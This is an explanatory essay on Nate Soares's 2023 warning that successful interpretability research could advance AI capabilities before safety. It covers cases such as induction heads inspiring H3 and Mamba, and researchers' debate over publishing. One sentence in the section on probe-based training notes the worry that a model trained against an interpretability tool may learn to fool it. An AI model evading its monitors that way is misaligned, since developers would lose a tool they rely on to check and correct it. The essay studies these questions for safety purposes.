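# Nate Soares's warning that successful interpretability research may become dangerous

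## What Soares argued

In spring 2023, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that successful research into how neural networks work internally could show people how to build more powerful AI before it shows them how to make AI safe. He asked the researchers to be ready to stop publishing before that happens.

Soares made the argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), an eight-paragraph post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety publish. The post appeared between 27 March and 16 April 2023, since a digest of top forum posts from that period includes it. Soares is a former Google engineer and now president of MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded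 MIRI. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks there is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left. His pessimism matters to the argument because someone who expected powerful AI to turn out well would worry much less about it arriving sooner.

### Interpretability and capabilities

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts until the network performs well. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows, so its developers can use it without knowing how it reaches an answer. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying its internals. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms the network has learned.

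Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in the book's online supplement, on the page *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*. In 2024, language models kept answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which words and sentences produced the strongest activations at each position in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. (Activations are the numbers a network produces while it processes an input.) When they asked the model which number was bigger, some of the strongest activations were ones usually associated with the September 11 attacks, calendar dates or Bible verses. As a date or verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

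Many people count interpretability research as safety work because an AI system's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Alignment, the effort to make even very capable AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, would be easier if researchers could look inside the systems and check. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that progress in the field promises greater assurance about how AI systems will behave. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that interpretability will mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

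Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities research aims to make them do more, or do the same with fewer resources. Soares wrote of advancing the "capabilities frontier" without defining it. The frontier usually means what the best existing systems can do, and advancing it means making possible something that none of them could do before. When safety work has that effect as a by-product, people in the field call the effect a capabilities externality.

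### The premises

Soares wrote in plain prose and numbered nothing. As a list of premises, with his hedges left in, the argument runs like this:

1. It is "entirely plausible" that a better understanding of modern AI systems will help capabilities researchers improve them significantly.
2. His guess is that the field, as of 2023, is not close to insights of that kind.
3. His guess is also that if the field succeeds well enough to matter strategically, it will start stumbling across serious capability improvements before it "saves us".
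4. Open publication gives those improvements to people who will use them to push the frontier.

So interpretability researchers will need to start working privately before that point.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an earlier summary of the thinking of a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, lists much the same prospect as Premise 1 among the field's benefits. Machine learning advances largely by trial and error: people try techniques on a benchmark and keep the ones that work. Olah thought that with much better interpretability tools they might design systems deliberately, because they would understand why their models work and how to improve them. He expected this to improve safety, since builders who know why a system works also learn how it fails. Soares saw danger in the same prospect. The 9.11 demonstration is a small example of interpretability also improving capabilities,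 since the researchers found a stray influence inside the model and left the model slightly better at comparing numbers.

Premise 4 is mostly implicit in the post. Soares conceded that open sharing could in principle both bring powerful AI sooner and improve humanity's odds, but said only that he suspected otherwise. The conclusion depends on that suspicion, because someone who believed that shared understanding helps safety more than the acceleration hurts it could accept all four premises and keep publishing.

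### Why the order of events carries the argument

The case for closing the research early depends on when the capability gains come, and premise 1 establishes only that they are possible. If premise 3 were false and the understanding that makes AI safe came first, researchers could publish all the way to a solution, and people would already know how to handle the gains when they arrived.

Soares gave no reason for premise 3 in the post, but he supplied one later that year in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expects that anyone who could see in detail how a language model produces its output would find a mess of coincidences and hacks, as people do when they look closely at codebases and bureaucracies. Untangling the mess well enough to aim the AI would also make the AI more capable, because the mess is inefficient, error-prone and sometimes self-defeating.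 He guesses that researchers would notice that a network's design was making it perform worse before they noticed that it was pursuing the wrong thing.

Most of this supports premise 1. Where Soares directly discusses the ordering itself, he offers little more than a guess. A better reason can be drawn from a later part of the essay, where he compares testing an AI to making a man called Bob mock-dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. You learn little from the test, because Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up. By contrast, an engineer who thinks she has found an inefficiency in a network can fix it and run a benchmark to find out whether she was right. Researchers get quick feedback on capability insights but not on insights about what a system would do with real power, so usable capability gains would tend to come first.

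Much of the disagreement over premise 3 is about how well people must understand AI to make it safe. Soares has a very demanding standard for success. In the essay he imagines several teams who can write by hand small programs that do parts of what trained AI does, who predict strange failures before anyone observes them, and who hold competing theories of how AI minds will change as they grow. People who understood AI that well would almost certainly know how to improve it. But a researcher who would be content with a tool that reliably catches a model lying could plausibly succeed without learning much about how to build a better model.

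Soares notes two exceptions in footnotes. There is a small chance that an unknown system is simple and well designed, which would leave less to untangle. The AI might also already be correcting its own flaws, in which case a researcher who took a snapshot would find little left to improve and could still see that its aims were bad. Soares thinks the second case would come too late to help anyone.

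### What would count against it

Premise 2 makes the warning conditional, which is why the post's title contains an "if". Soares predicted that interpretability would produce capability gains once it had come close to strategic success, and he said it had not. He therefore expected to see no such gains up to 2023. One commenter under the post knew of no case in which interpretability had contributed to improvements of any kind, and another knew of two papers on language models, both from the same laboratory. Neither observation bears on his prediction about later research.

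The second commenter also passed on an argument that the past is a poor guide, which came from a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and others. Apart from scale, most advances in machine learning seemed to come from people tinkering with network designs and keeping whatever worked. Tinkering gets more expensive as models grow. Researchers who can no longer afford to try everything may look for insight instead, and interpretability is an obvious source of it.

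Uneventful years don't refute this argument, which is a reason to be suspicious of it unless something else could. The clearest refutation would be a strategically important safety success that was not preceded by a significant capability gain. For example, interpretability research might let developers find and remove a dangerous aim in a leading model without first having taught anyone how to build a stronger one. A series of smaller safety successes with no capability by-products would gradually weaken premise 3. A lack of published capability gains would be weaker evidence, since companies have commercial reasons not to disclose what makes their models better.

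The argument also has a practical weakness. Soares wants researchers to start keeping their work private before a certain point, but gives them no way to tell when that point is near. He named no threshold in 2023. In the supplement to the book, he and Yudkowsky guess that interpretability has covered somewhere from a fiftieth to a five-thousandth of the distance it must go before it can deal with AI's major problems. The estimate makes clear that they think the field is far from finished, but its range spans a factor of a hundred, which is too wide to help researchers decide when to stop publishing.

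### What he did not ask for

Soares opened by saying that he had long publicly supported interpretability research and still did. He ranked it among the best research that many people can pursue in small steps. He thought the field should grow and acknowledged that secrecy would hinder its growth. He also did not consider interpretability the main way that insights leak. In his view, people who want AI researchers to keep their insights private should oppose the open publication of capabilities work long before they turn to interpretability.

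For the later stage, he favoured a network across organisations whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to push the frontier. He left it to researchers to decide whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and admitted that he had no good solution. He said his aim was to keep the "Overton window" open, so that people could claim a trade-off exists without being dismissed out of hand. He acknowledged that the reasons for keeping research private might be outweighed.

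Soares's forecast that researchers "will need to start doing research privately" is strong, even though he presents it as a guess, but his request is mild. To contradict him, a critic would have to deny the trade-off or the order of events. Showing that publishing is worth the risk today would not be enough, because Soares thought roughly the same when he wrote the post.

### Two senses of "dual-use"

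People call interpretability dual-use, meaning usable for good and for harm, with two different harms in mind. Soares worries that the understanding that helps someone align a model also helps someone else build a more capable one. The other concern is that attackers can use the same findings as defenders. If researchers learn which internal features make a model refuse dangerous requests, a developer can reinforce the refusals, but an attacker with access to the model's parameters can remove them. Removing them makes the model less guarded but no more capable.

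Researchers who find a weakness that attackers could exploit can tell the developer privately and wait for a fix, as people do with software flaws. That doesn't work for an insight that makes AI more powerful, because there is nothing to fix and the developers of leading models are the people Soares would least want to tell.

One commenter on the post went further than Soares, arguing that effective alignment research is capabilities research almost by definition, since the power to steer a strong AI system is itself a powerful capability. Soares described only a tendency, so his view allows for safety findings that don't help anyone build anything. Sorting findings one by one could therefore make sense on his view, but not on the commenter's.

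### What he has said since

By the end of October 2023, Soares had published *AI as a science* and become less hopeful. He still credited mechanistic interpretability with laying an important foundation for a future science of artificial minds. But he no longer thought it feasible to finish the alignment work before the capabilities arrive, barring an uncharacteristic theoretical triumph. He wanted the rallying cry to be "stop entirely" rather than a call for a pause to buy time for alignment research.

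The 2025 book describes people who work in interpretability as heroes, and in the supplement Yudkowsky and Soares call themselves fans of the field. They recall telling a large philanthropic foundation, about a decade earlier, to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way, and they say they would give the same advice today. They guess that in early 2025 the field had about 0.1 percent as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01 percent as much money. They also think it has a very long way to go. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained every number inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability has not reached a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure.

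They praise interpretability research but insist that reading an AI's mind is different from steering it. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page of the supplement, retells the story of the Titan submersible. Its operator, OceanGate, answered critics of the carbon-fibre hull by pointing to the sensors that monitored it. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors registered a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* makes the parallel argument about AI, that developers who read a model's thoughts might discover that they should not trust it and still have no way to make it trustworthy.

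Soares now argues for an international ban on research toward superintelligence, as he did in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). The book's website carries a draft treaty for such a ban. Under its *Article VIII*, an international body would classify research that makes leading models more capable or cheaper to develop as controlled or banned, and signatory countries could not publish, teach or fund the banned research. The article does not mention interpretability, but read literally, it would cover an interpretability finding that improved the methods for building such models. It would thus replace the voluntary discretion Soares had once asked for with a legal prohibition.

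Soares still supports interpretability research and still thinks it insufficient, but his emphasis has changed. In 2023 he warned about what would happen if the field succeeded, whereas the supplement's main page on interpretability focuses on how little it has achieved and does not repeat his call for secrecy. Asking for a billion dollars is in tension with the older warning, because money would bring the dangerous stage nearer. The two fit together better if the ban comes first, since a law against using new insights to build stronger models would prevent much of what he had wanted secrecy to prevent.

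## Has interpretability made AI more capable?

Soares's argument begins with the premise that understanding AI systems better could help people make them stronger. In 2023 two AI safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, described three ways this could happen. A finding might directly improve a system, as when someone rebuilds a network to make it easier to understand and the new network turns out to be better. A finding might also give someone else the idea for a new design. Or interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development, for example by showing quickly whether a round of training had taught a model the intended concept. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no direct improvements, but they knew of two papers that drew on interpretability for a new design. Both papers cited the same discovery, the induction head.

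### What an induction head does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers. Their central component, attention, compares each token with the tokens before it and copies information from the ones that match. Each attention layer has several heads, which make different comparisons in parallel.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer records at "sat" that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that record to find "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This works for any two tokens, even in a random sequence.

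The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, presented this as a contribution to safety. They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict text better when it has more preceding text. When they disabled the heads in small models, in-context learning dropped sharply. For large models, most of their evidence was correlational.

### How H3 used the idea

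Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, the state, and updating it as each token arrives:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the new input, $x_i$ the state and $y_i$ the output. The matrix $A$ determines what the state keeps from one step to the next. In 2022 these models needed less compute than transformers on long texts but were clearly worse at language.

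To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) gave two-layer models two small tests in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They cited Olsson and colleagues, who had argued that the ability to solve such tasks explains most in-context learning. In the induction test, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space designs, and H3 was the new one. The scores are percentages.

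| Design | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

From the failures of the older designs, Fu and colleagues inferred that two abilities were missing: remembering a token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They built the H3 layer to supply both. It turns the input into three signals, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and combines them with two state space models:

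$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. Suppose the layer must associate "a" with "2". When "2" arrives, the shift model still holds the token just before it. Multiplying the two passes "2" on only because that token was "a". The diagonal model then stores "2" for the rest of the sequence, and multiplying by $Q$ outputs it when "a" appears again. The parts work much like the two heads in a transformer, one keeping track of the previous token and the other finding the match.

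The layer also helped with real text. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, worse than a transformer's 20.6, but a hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest scored 19.6.

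### How much credit interpretability deserves

H3 is a documented case in which an interpretability finding contributed to a more capable design. It is harder to say how much counterfactual credit the finding deserves, meaning how much of the later advance would have been delayed or would not have happened without it.

One comparison in the same experiment lowers the estimate considerably. Gated State Spaces, an older layer not designed around induction, scored 24.0 on its own but 19.8 once it too had two attention layers. H3's lead over it shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. Most of the hybrid's advantage over a transformer could therefore have been achieved by combining older layers with a little attention. The new layer does account for H3's 3.0-point lead without attention, but that wasn't enough to beat the transformer.

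The tests were not entirely new either. *Zoology* (2023) traces associative recall to research on memory in neural networks between 1969 and 1982, and lists several papers from 2014 to 2017 that tested networks on a very similar task. The multiplications in H3 came from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation that attention requires. The induction-head work added a reason to think that these particular toy tasks mattered for language. With many toy tasks to choose from, this probably saved the designers some time, but it is hard to argue that nobody would have arrived at H3's design without it.

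### From H3 to Mamba

Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They used recall and induction tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to identify which properties of attention they should keep in a replacement that needed less computation. These included dependence on the content of the input and the ability to connect tokens at any distance. Their design, of which H3 is a special case, alternates long convolutions, which mix information across the whole text, with multiplications by the input. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less computation and no attention layers.

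Poli and colleagues also cited the induction-head paper as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, which gave them a reason to look for a replacement. In an acknowledgement quoted in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, they wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" inspiring research on the mechanistic understanding of transformers. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but this one is unusually explicit in crediting earlier research as necessary to the work.

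Chan was unimpressed at first. He commented under the case study that authors had credited interpretability before, but that as far as he knew, none of the resulting advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose their advantage as the networks grow, and he saw little reason to expect H3 to be different. But he added that a single exception could have a very large effect, and that because exceptions are rare, a run of failures is weak evidence that none will occur.

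*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) started from the observation that earlier state space models update their state in the same way whatever the input is, so they cannot selectively keep some tokens and ignore others. Gu and Dao illustrated the problem with two tasks, induction and selective copying. The second is a variation on a 2016 test in which the model must pick out relevant tokens from among irrelevant ones. To fix the problem, they computed some of the state space parameters from the current token. This ruled out the usual fast training method, so they also devised an algorithm that made the new version efficient on graphics chips. Their model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

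In March 2024 Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that mechanistic interpretability has concrete side effects on AI capabilities. He and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, had argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and he now found that argument "substantially weaker". He had changed his mind only about how far the designs might go. He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, though he wasn't sure, because people had studied toy tasks long before. Someone replied that the phrase "inspired by" doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, and that state space models could plausibly have reached the same point without it.

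Gu and Dao give some support to that reply. They call selection "quite natural" and note that earlier researchers had tried special cases of it but were limited by the amount of computation it required. If computation was the main obstacle, the decisive contribution was the algorithm, which did not come from work on induction heads.

### Hybrids in large models

Chan's early scepticism about scaling has not held up well. *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes a growing class of language models that mix attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size state through the text, as state space models do. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, has three recurrent layers, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, for every attention layer.

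A Gated DeltaNet layer stores associations between keys and values in a matrix, $S$. For each new token it fades the old matrix a little, looks up the value it already holds for the token's key, and writes in only the difference from the new value:

$$S_t = \widetilde{S}_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t \big(v_t - \widetilde{S}_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\big)^{\top}$$

The faded matrix is $\widetilde{S}_{t-1}$, the key and value are $k_t$ and $v_t$, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the layer writes. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen Team compared three models of 25 billion parameters. The pure transformer averaged 49.87 percent over nine benchmarks, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.81 percent. A third model, in which three quarters of the attention layers were replaced with ones that attended only to the nearest 128 tokens, averaged 51.15 percent. The team cautioned that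 the comparison does not show which component causes each improvement.

Other developers have made similar choices. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) presents a 550-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that combines attention with layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. NVIDIA measured its output speed at 5.9 times that of GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times that of Kimi-K2.6, two other large open models, at similar accuracy. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a three-to-one hybrid with a refined version of Gated DeltaNet. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is an exception, describing a model that keeps the transformer and compresses its attention. The developers of the strongest closed models generally don't publish their designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are hybrids.

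So designs descended from Mamba have reached large, widely used models, but these later designs have a weaker link to interpretability. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet builds on Mamba-2, but credits the idea of a writing strength to papers from 1960 and 2021. The Qwen Team likewise explains the Gated DeltaNet layer as a form of "fast-weight memory", an older idea. NVIDIA says it uses Mamba-2 to generate text more efficiently. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that a Mamba-2 layer stores a constant amount of information however long the text grows.

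Parts of H3's design may remain in later models. Gu and Dao based Mamba's basic block partly on H3, and Gated DeltaNet runs a short convolution over recent tokens, much as H3's shift model does. The weakness identified by the toy tasks also persists. The Qwen Team uses attention in one of every four layers because a fixed-size state cannot exactly retrieve earlier tokens, the ability that the induction and recall tasks measured.

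### Attention sinks

Other research comes closer to a direct improvement. The weights an attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when none of those tokens is relevant. Often it goes to the first token, whatever that happens to be. Researchers call this an attention sink.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) largely eliminated the attention sink, the excess attention that models give to the first token. They tested more than 30 ways of adding a gate, a small learned filter that can turn a signal down, and found that it worked best directly after attention. The average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. In a separate comparison of 15-billion-parameter models, the best gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Training also became more stable. *What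 Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 uses the gate in its attention layers.

This work began as a study of gating, although it looks like a success for research on sinks. The researchers found that the gate removed the sink, then used that finding to help explain why gating worked. Capabilities research produced the understanding here, which is the reverse of what Soares feared.

The better example is a change to the attention formula itself. If $x_i$ is the score that a head gives to token $i$, the modified weight is

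$$w_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

where $s$ is a number that each head learns. Without the $e^s$ term this is ordinary attention. With it, the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one, so the head no longer needs a sink. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, researchers devised learned terms of this kind from the insight that a sink acts like a fixed bias, and both GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and MiMo-V2-Flash use this one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the GPT-OSS version to a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a fixed constant, and mentions reports that it made training more stable.

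If the survey is right, people noticed something odd inside trained networks, worked out what it was for, and changed the design of later models because of it. That supports Soares's premise more directly than H3 does. But the gain was modest and required far less than a full account of how a model works. Miller could also argue for the change from the formula alone, because ordinary attention makes every head attend to something.

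### Interpretability as a training method

In all these cases, the capability gain came from people using a finding that someone else had made. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use interpretability to control training itself. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this "intentional design" and compares it to genetic engineering, and today's training to selective breeding.

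In the essay's example, a model trained on texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. With interpretability tools, a developer could break the update from each text into labelled parts and keep only the arithmetic. Deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model then learns to talk like a pirate in another way, but Goodfire reports that other algorithms can select what the model learns. The company expects the same approach to help align models and to let them learn efficiently from feedback in plain language, which would improve both safety and capability. It also says it is not trying to build a general superintelligence.

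*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used interpretability to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to retract or correct its hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The paper trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to estimate whether a claim was false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model maintained, retracted or corrected it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made the well-scored ones more likely. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided the labels for training the probes and could search the web to check the original claims. Once trained, the probes were about 90 times cheaper per scored correction than Gemini.

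The complete system, which runs the probes while the model answers and chooses the best of 32 attempted corrections, reduced hallucinations by 58 percent without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself. Inserting corrections as the model wrote its answer contributed 13 points by fixing the flagged claims and 35 by making the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no new training, the original model hallucinated roughly 31 percent less.

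This is the clearest case of interpretability tools speeding up development, since the probes replaced a much more expensive way of checking answers. But a safety researcher would also want this gain, and the model had 12 billion parameters, far from the frontier. Critics of this kind of training mainly fear that a model trained against an interpretability tool will learn to fool it, leaving developers with a tool they can no longer trust. Faster progress is not their main concern.

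### The price of building for interpretability

However, models built to be interpretable usually perform worse. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has noted this for several techniques, including forcing a network to keep concepts separate, dividing it into modules, and passing its information through a bottleneck. He allows for exceptions, such as some architectures and model-editing tools. Hobbhahn and Chan also knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had made it more capable. Their closest example was a design called SoLU, which gained some interpretability with almost no loss in performance.

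The performance penalty on interpretable models is good evidence against the idea that a more understandable network will automatically be a better one. It is much weaker evidence about what people can do with an understanding of ordinary networks. Fu and colleagues used an explanation of how transformers work to build H3, which they did not make easier to interpret than a transformer. The penalty does not prevent this use of interpretability research.

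## How interpretability researchers replied

The fullest exchange on Soares's question grew out of H3, the language model design that drew on the discovery of induction heads. People on Twitter worried that safety research had helped someone build a stronger model, and Hobbhahn and Chan began discussing whether interpretability researchers should publish their findings. On 21 April 2023 they posted their view, together with short opinions from five people who work on alignment, including Soares.

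The researchers first argued for publishing. Alignment is probably hard, so solving it will probably take many people who can build on one another's work. Newcomers and people without connections can't read documents that circulate privately. Academics need publications for their careers, and papers at machine learning conferences attract researchers who might never have heard of the field. Authors who expect strangers to read their work also check it more carefully. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that publishing is good as long as it doesn't advance capabilities more than alignment. Most of the disagreement was about that condition.

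### Is the effect too small to matter?

A contributor who signed only as Richard would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research. He thought the danger was so small that he suspected people who raised it were following a moral rule instead of estimating consequences. Neel Nanda was a little more worried, and wanted researchers to check whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models. But he thought the decision to publish mattered less than the choice of what to research. In his view, if publishing a project would do harm, the researcher should usually have picked a different one. He thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse people. He said newcomers in particular should stop worrying, because a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

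A commenter under the post argued that publishing a finding openly gives interpretability a much larger proportional boost than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. Someone commenting on the H3 case study drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that most findings will get used in capabilities work because far more people work on it. A third commenter said the numbers don't settle the question, because one more way to improve capabilities may add little if there are already many, while a single workable approach to alignment could be hugely valuable. This is a good answer for ordinary findings, but not for a finding much better than the ideas capabilities researchers already have, which is the kind Soares had in mind.

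Hobbhahn and Chan objected more generally to relying on the field's harmless record. They thought interpretability's usefulness for capabilities probably grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment, since both come from understanding the model better. If so, the lack of capability gains may only show that the field is still too weak to help with either. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

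Nanda largely accepted that interpretability's benefits to safety and capabilities grow in proportion, but still considered it far better on balance than most capabilities work. These views are consistent because proportional growth doesn't imply that dangerous capability gains would come first, as Soares's argument requires. The order depends on how much understanding each advance requires, so a safety method that requires only a little could still arrive before the dangerous capability gains.

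Counting the papers that cite interpretability may also understate its influence. One commenter pointed out that many machine learning syllabuses include Chris Olah's articles, and said that anyone trying to build powerful AI as fast as possible should want to hire him. A sceptic offered to bet that if good engineers each listed the ten most useful things to read, none of Olah's interpretability pieces would be among the ten most mentioned. The first commenter wasn't confident enough to take the bet without odds of two to one in his favour.

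When responding to critics who think interpretability is useless, its defenders make the opposite claim about capabilities, that the field has improved them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists models that benefited, including H3 and a state-of-the-art image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus found in 2013 using a new interpretability method. Researchers who cite these improvements as proof of the field's value can't also tell Soares that they are negligible.

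### Replies that accept the danger

Lucius Bushnaq, another of the five, agreed with Soares about the danger. He thought interpretability had been harmless so far because it was "really bad". His test for truly understanding language models was whether people could write one by hand in the programming language C, without any automatic training, that was roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Current designs came mostly from guesswork, and he saw little sign that they were near the limit of what existing hardware and data allow. Anyone who passed the test would therefore have a good chance of finding massive improvements. Bushnaq wanted researchers to establish norms of confidentiality early, because building them near the end would take up time when it was most precious.

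A commenter with similar views compared the field to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. Some insights may help alignment a little more than capabilities, but researchers would often learn which ones only years after publishing them. That would undermine Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to judge each project separately. They considered foundational insights the riskiest, because these can change how people design or train models. They saw less risk in methods for detecting something inside a model, and very little in further examples of a known result. Under their rule, the work on induction heads would have counted as risky, but they wrote the rule after seeing how H3's designers had used that work.

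Another commenter asked whether someone with a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network should publish it. A defender of openness thought the answer was unclear, because the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up further work, and with such a tool the research would be practically finished. This is close to Soares's position, which was to support the field now and stop publishing before it succeeds.

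James Payor thought interpretability research had already reached the dangerous stage Soares warned about. He wrote that whole classes of mechanistic interpretability aim to understand network designs in ways that would make them easier to improve. He admired Anthropic's research on transformers but expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". Someone replied that great work draws other researchers into the field. Payor answered that it also attracts people who want better designs, and gave Hyena, the successor to H3, as an example. He also distrusted prestige because capabilities researchers will give the most to work that helps them. He preferred to recruit through workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite.

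An academic at the University of Melbourne suggested that Payor's approach might give up a chance to move his colleagues into interpretability. They were already publishing many papers that the forum would call capabilities work. He expected that any he persuaded would switch because interpretability was interesting or prestigious, and would drift towards its dual-use parts. He still counted that as progress, because they were going to publish something anyway. His argument is convincing for people who would otherwise work on capabilities, but it gives no reason to publish a dangerous finding by someone who was already working on safety.

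### Aiming at a model's values

One commenter on the H3 case study thought researchers could avoid much of the danger by choosing narrower questions. Anthropic had explored how transformers work in general, and the papers he knew that used interpretability to improve capabilities all relied on that research. A smaller team had studied only how models come to have values, and had produced activation additions, a way to change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. He thought capability gains are easier to find, so a broad search will turn up mostly those, while a search confined to values is more likely to find something useful for alignment. He recommended studying values and reporting only what bears on the alignment problem.

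Two cases are weak evidence for this rule, and he acknowledged that someone should compare them more carefully. One reply mentioned another steering method, apparently inspired by interpretability work on a network that plays the board game Othello, and that work hardly counts as research on values. Another objection was that broad research can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Research with a narrow aim can also have broader effects. The researchers who trained Gemma to correct its own hallucinations were addressing a specific safety problem, but they also made a more useful product. Still, the distinction is practical because researchers can apply it before they start a project, when they have no findings to hide.

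### What secrecy would cost

In a comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, the user 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a theory that one big insight could complete. He saw it partly as a set of tools, which get better when people use them. PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained about it, corrected its documentation and rewrote parts of it. An interpretability tool restricted to a trusted group would miss most of this help. He conceded that secrecy might do much less harm if a single insight were what mattered.

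He then compared two possible worlds five years later. In the one he preferred, everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so to improve them, which has put capabilities six months ahead. In the other, capabilities are six months behind and the tools don't exist.

Six months in five years is a speed-up of about 10 percent. If it continued, a dangerous system that would otherwise be ten years away would arrive in about nine. A commenter on the April post guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by roughly the same amount. He thought this might shift the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percent, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If those guesses are right, the tools would need to reduce the risk only slightly to be worth the acceleration.

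But 1a3orn only assumed the six months. Soares expected the largest capability gains when interpretability came close to success, so small gains in the early years would be a poor guide to later ones. 1a3orn's argument also depends on the tools working. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that methods that are fairly robust and need little computation often give only a coarse picture of a model, while more detailed methods can need more computation than is practical for frontier models. More than three years into 1a3orn's five years, developers still can't easily look inside their best models in the way he imagined.

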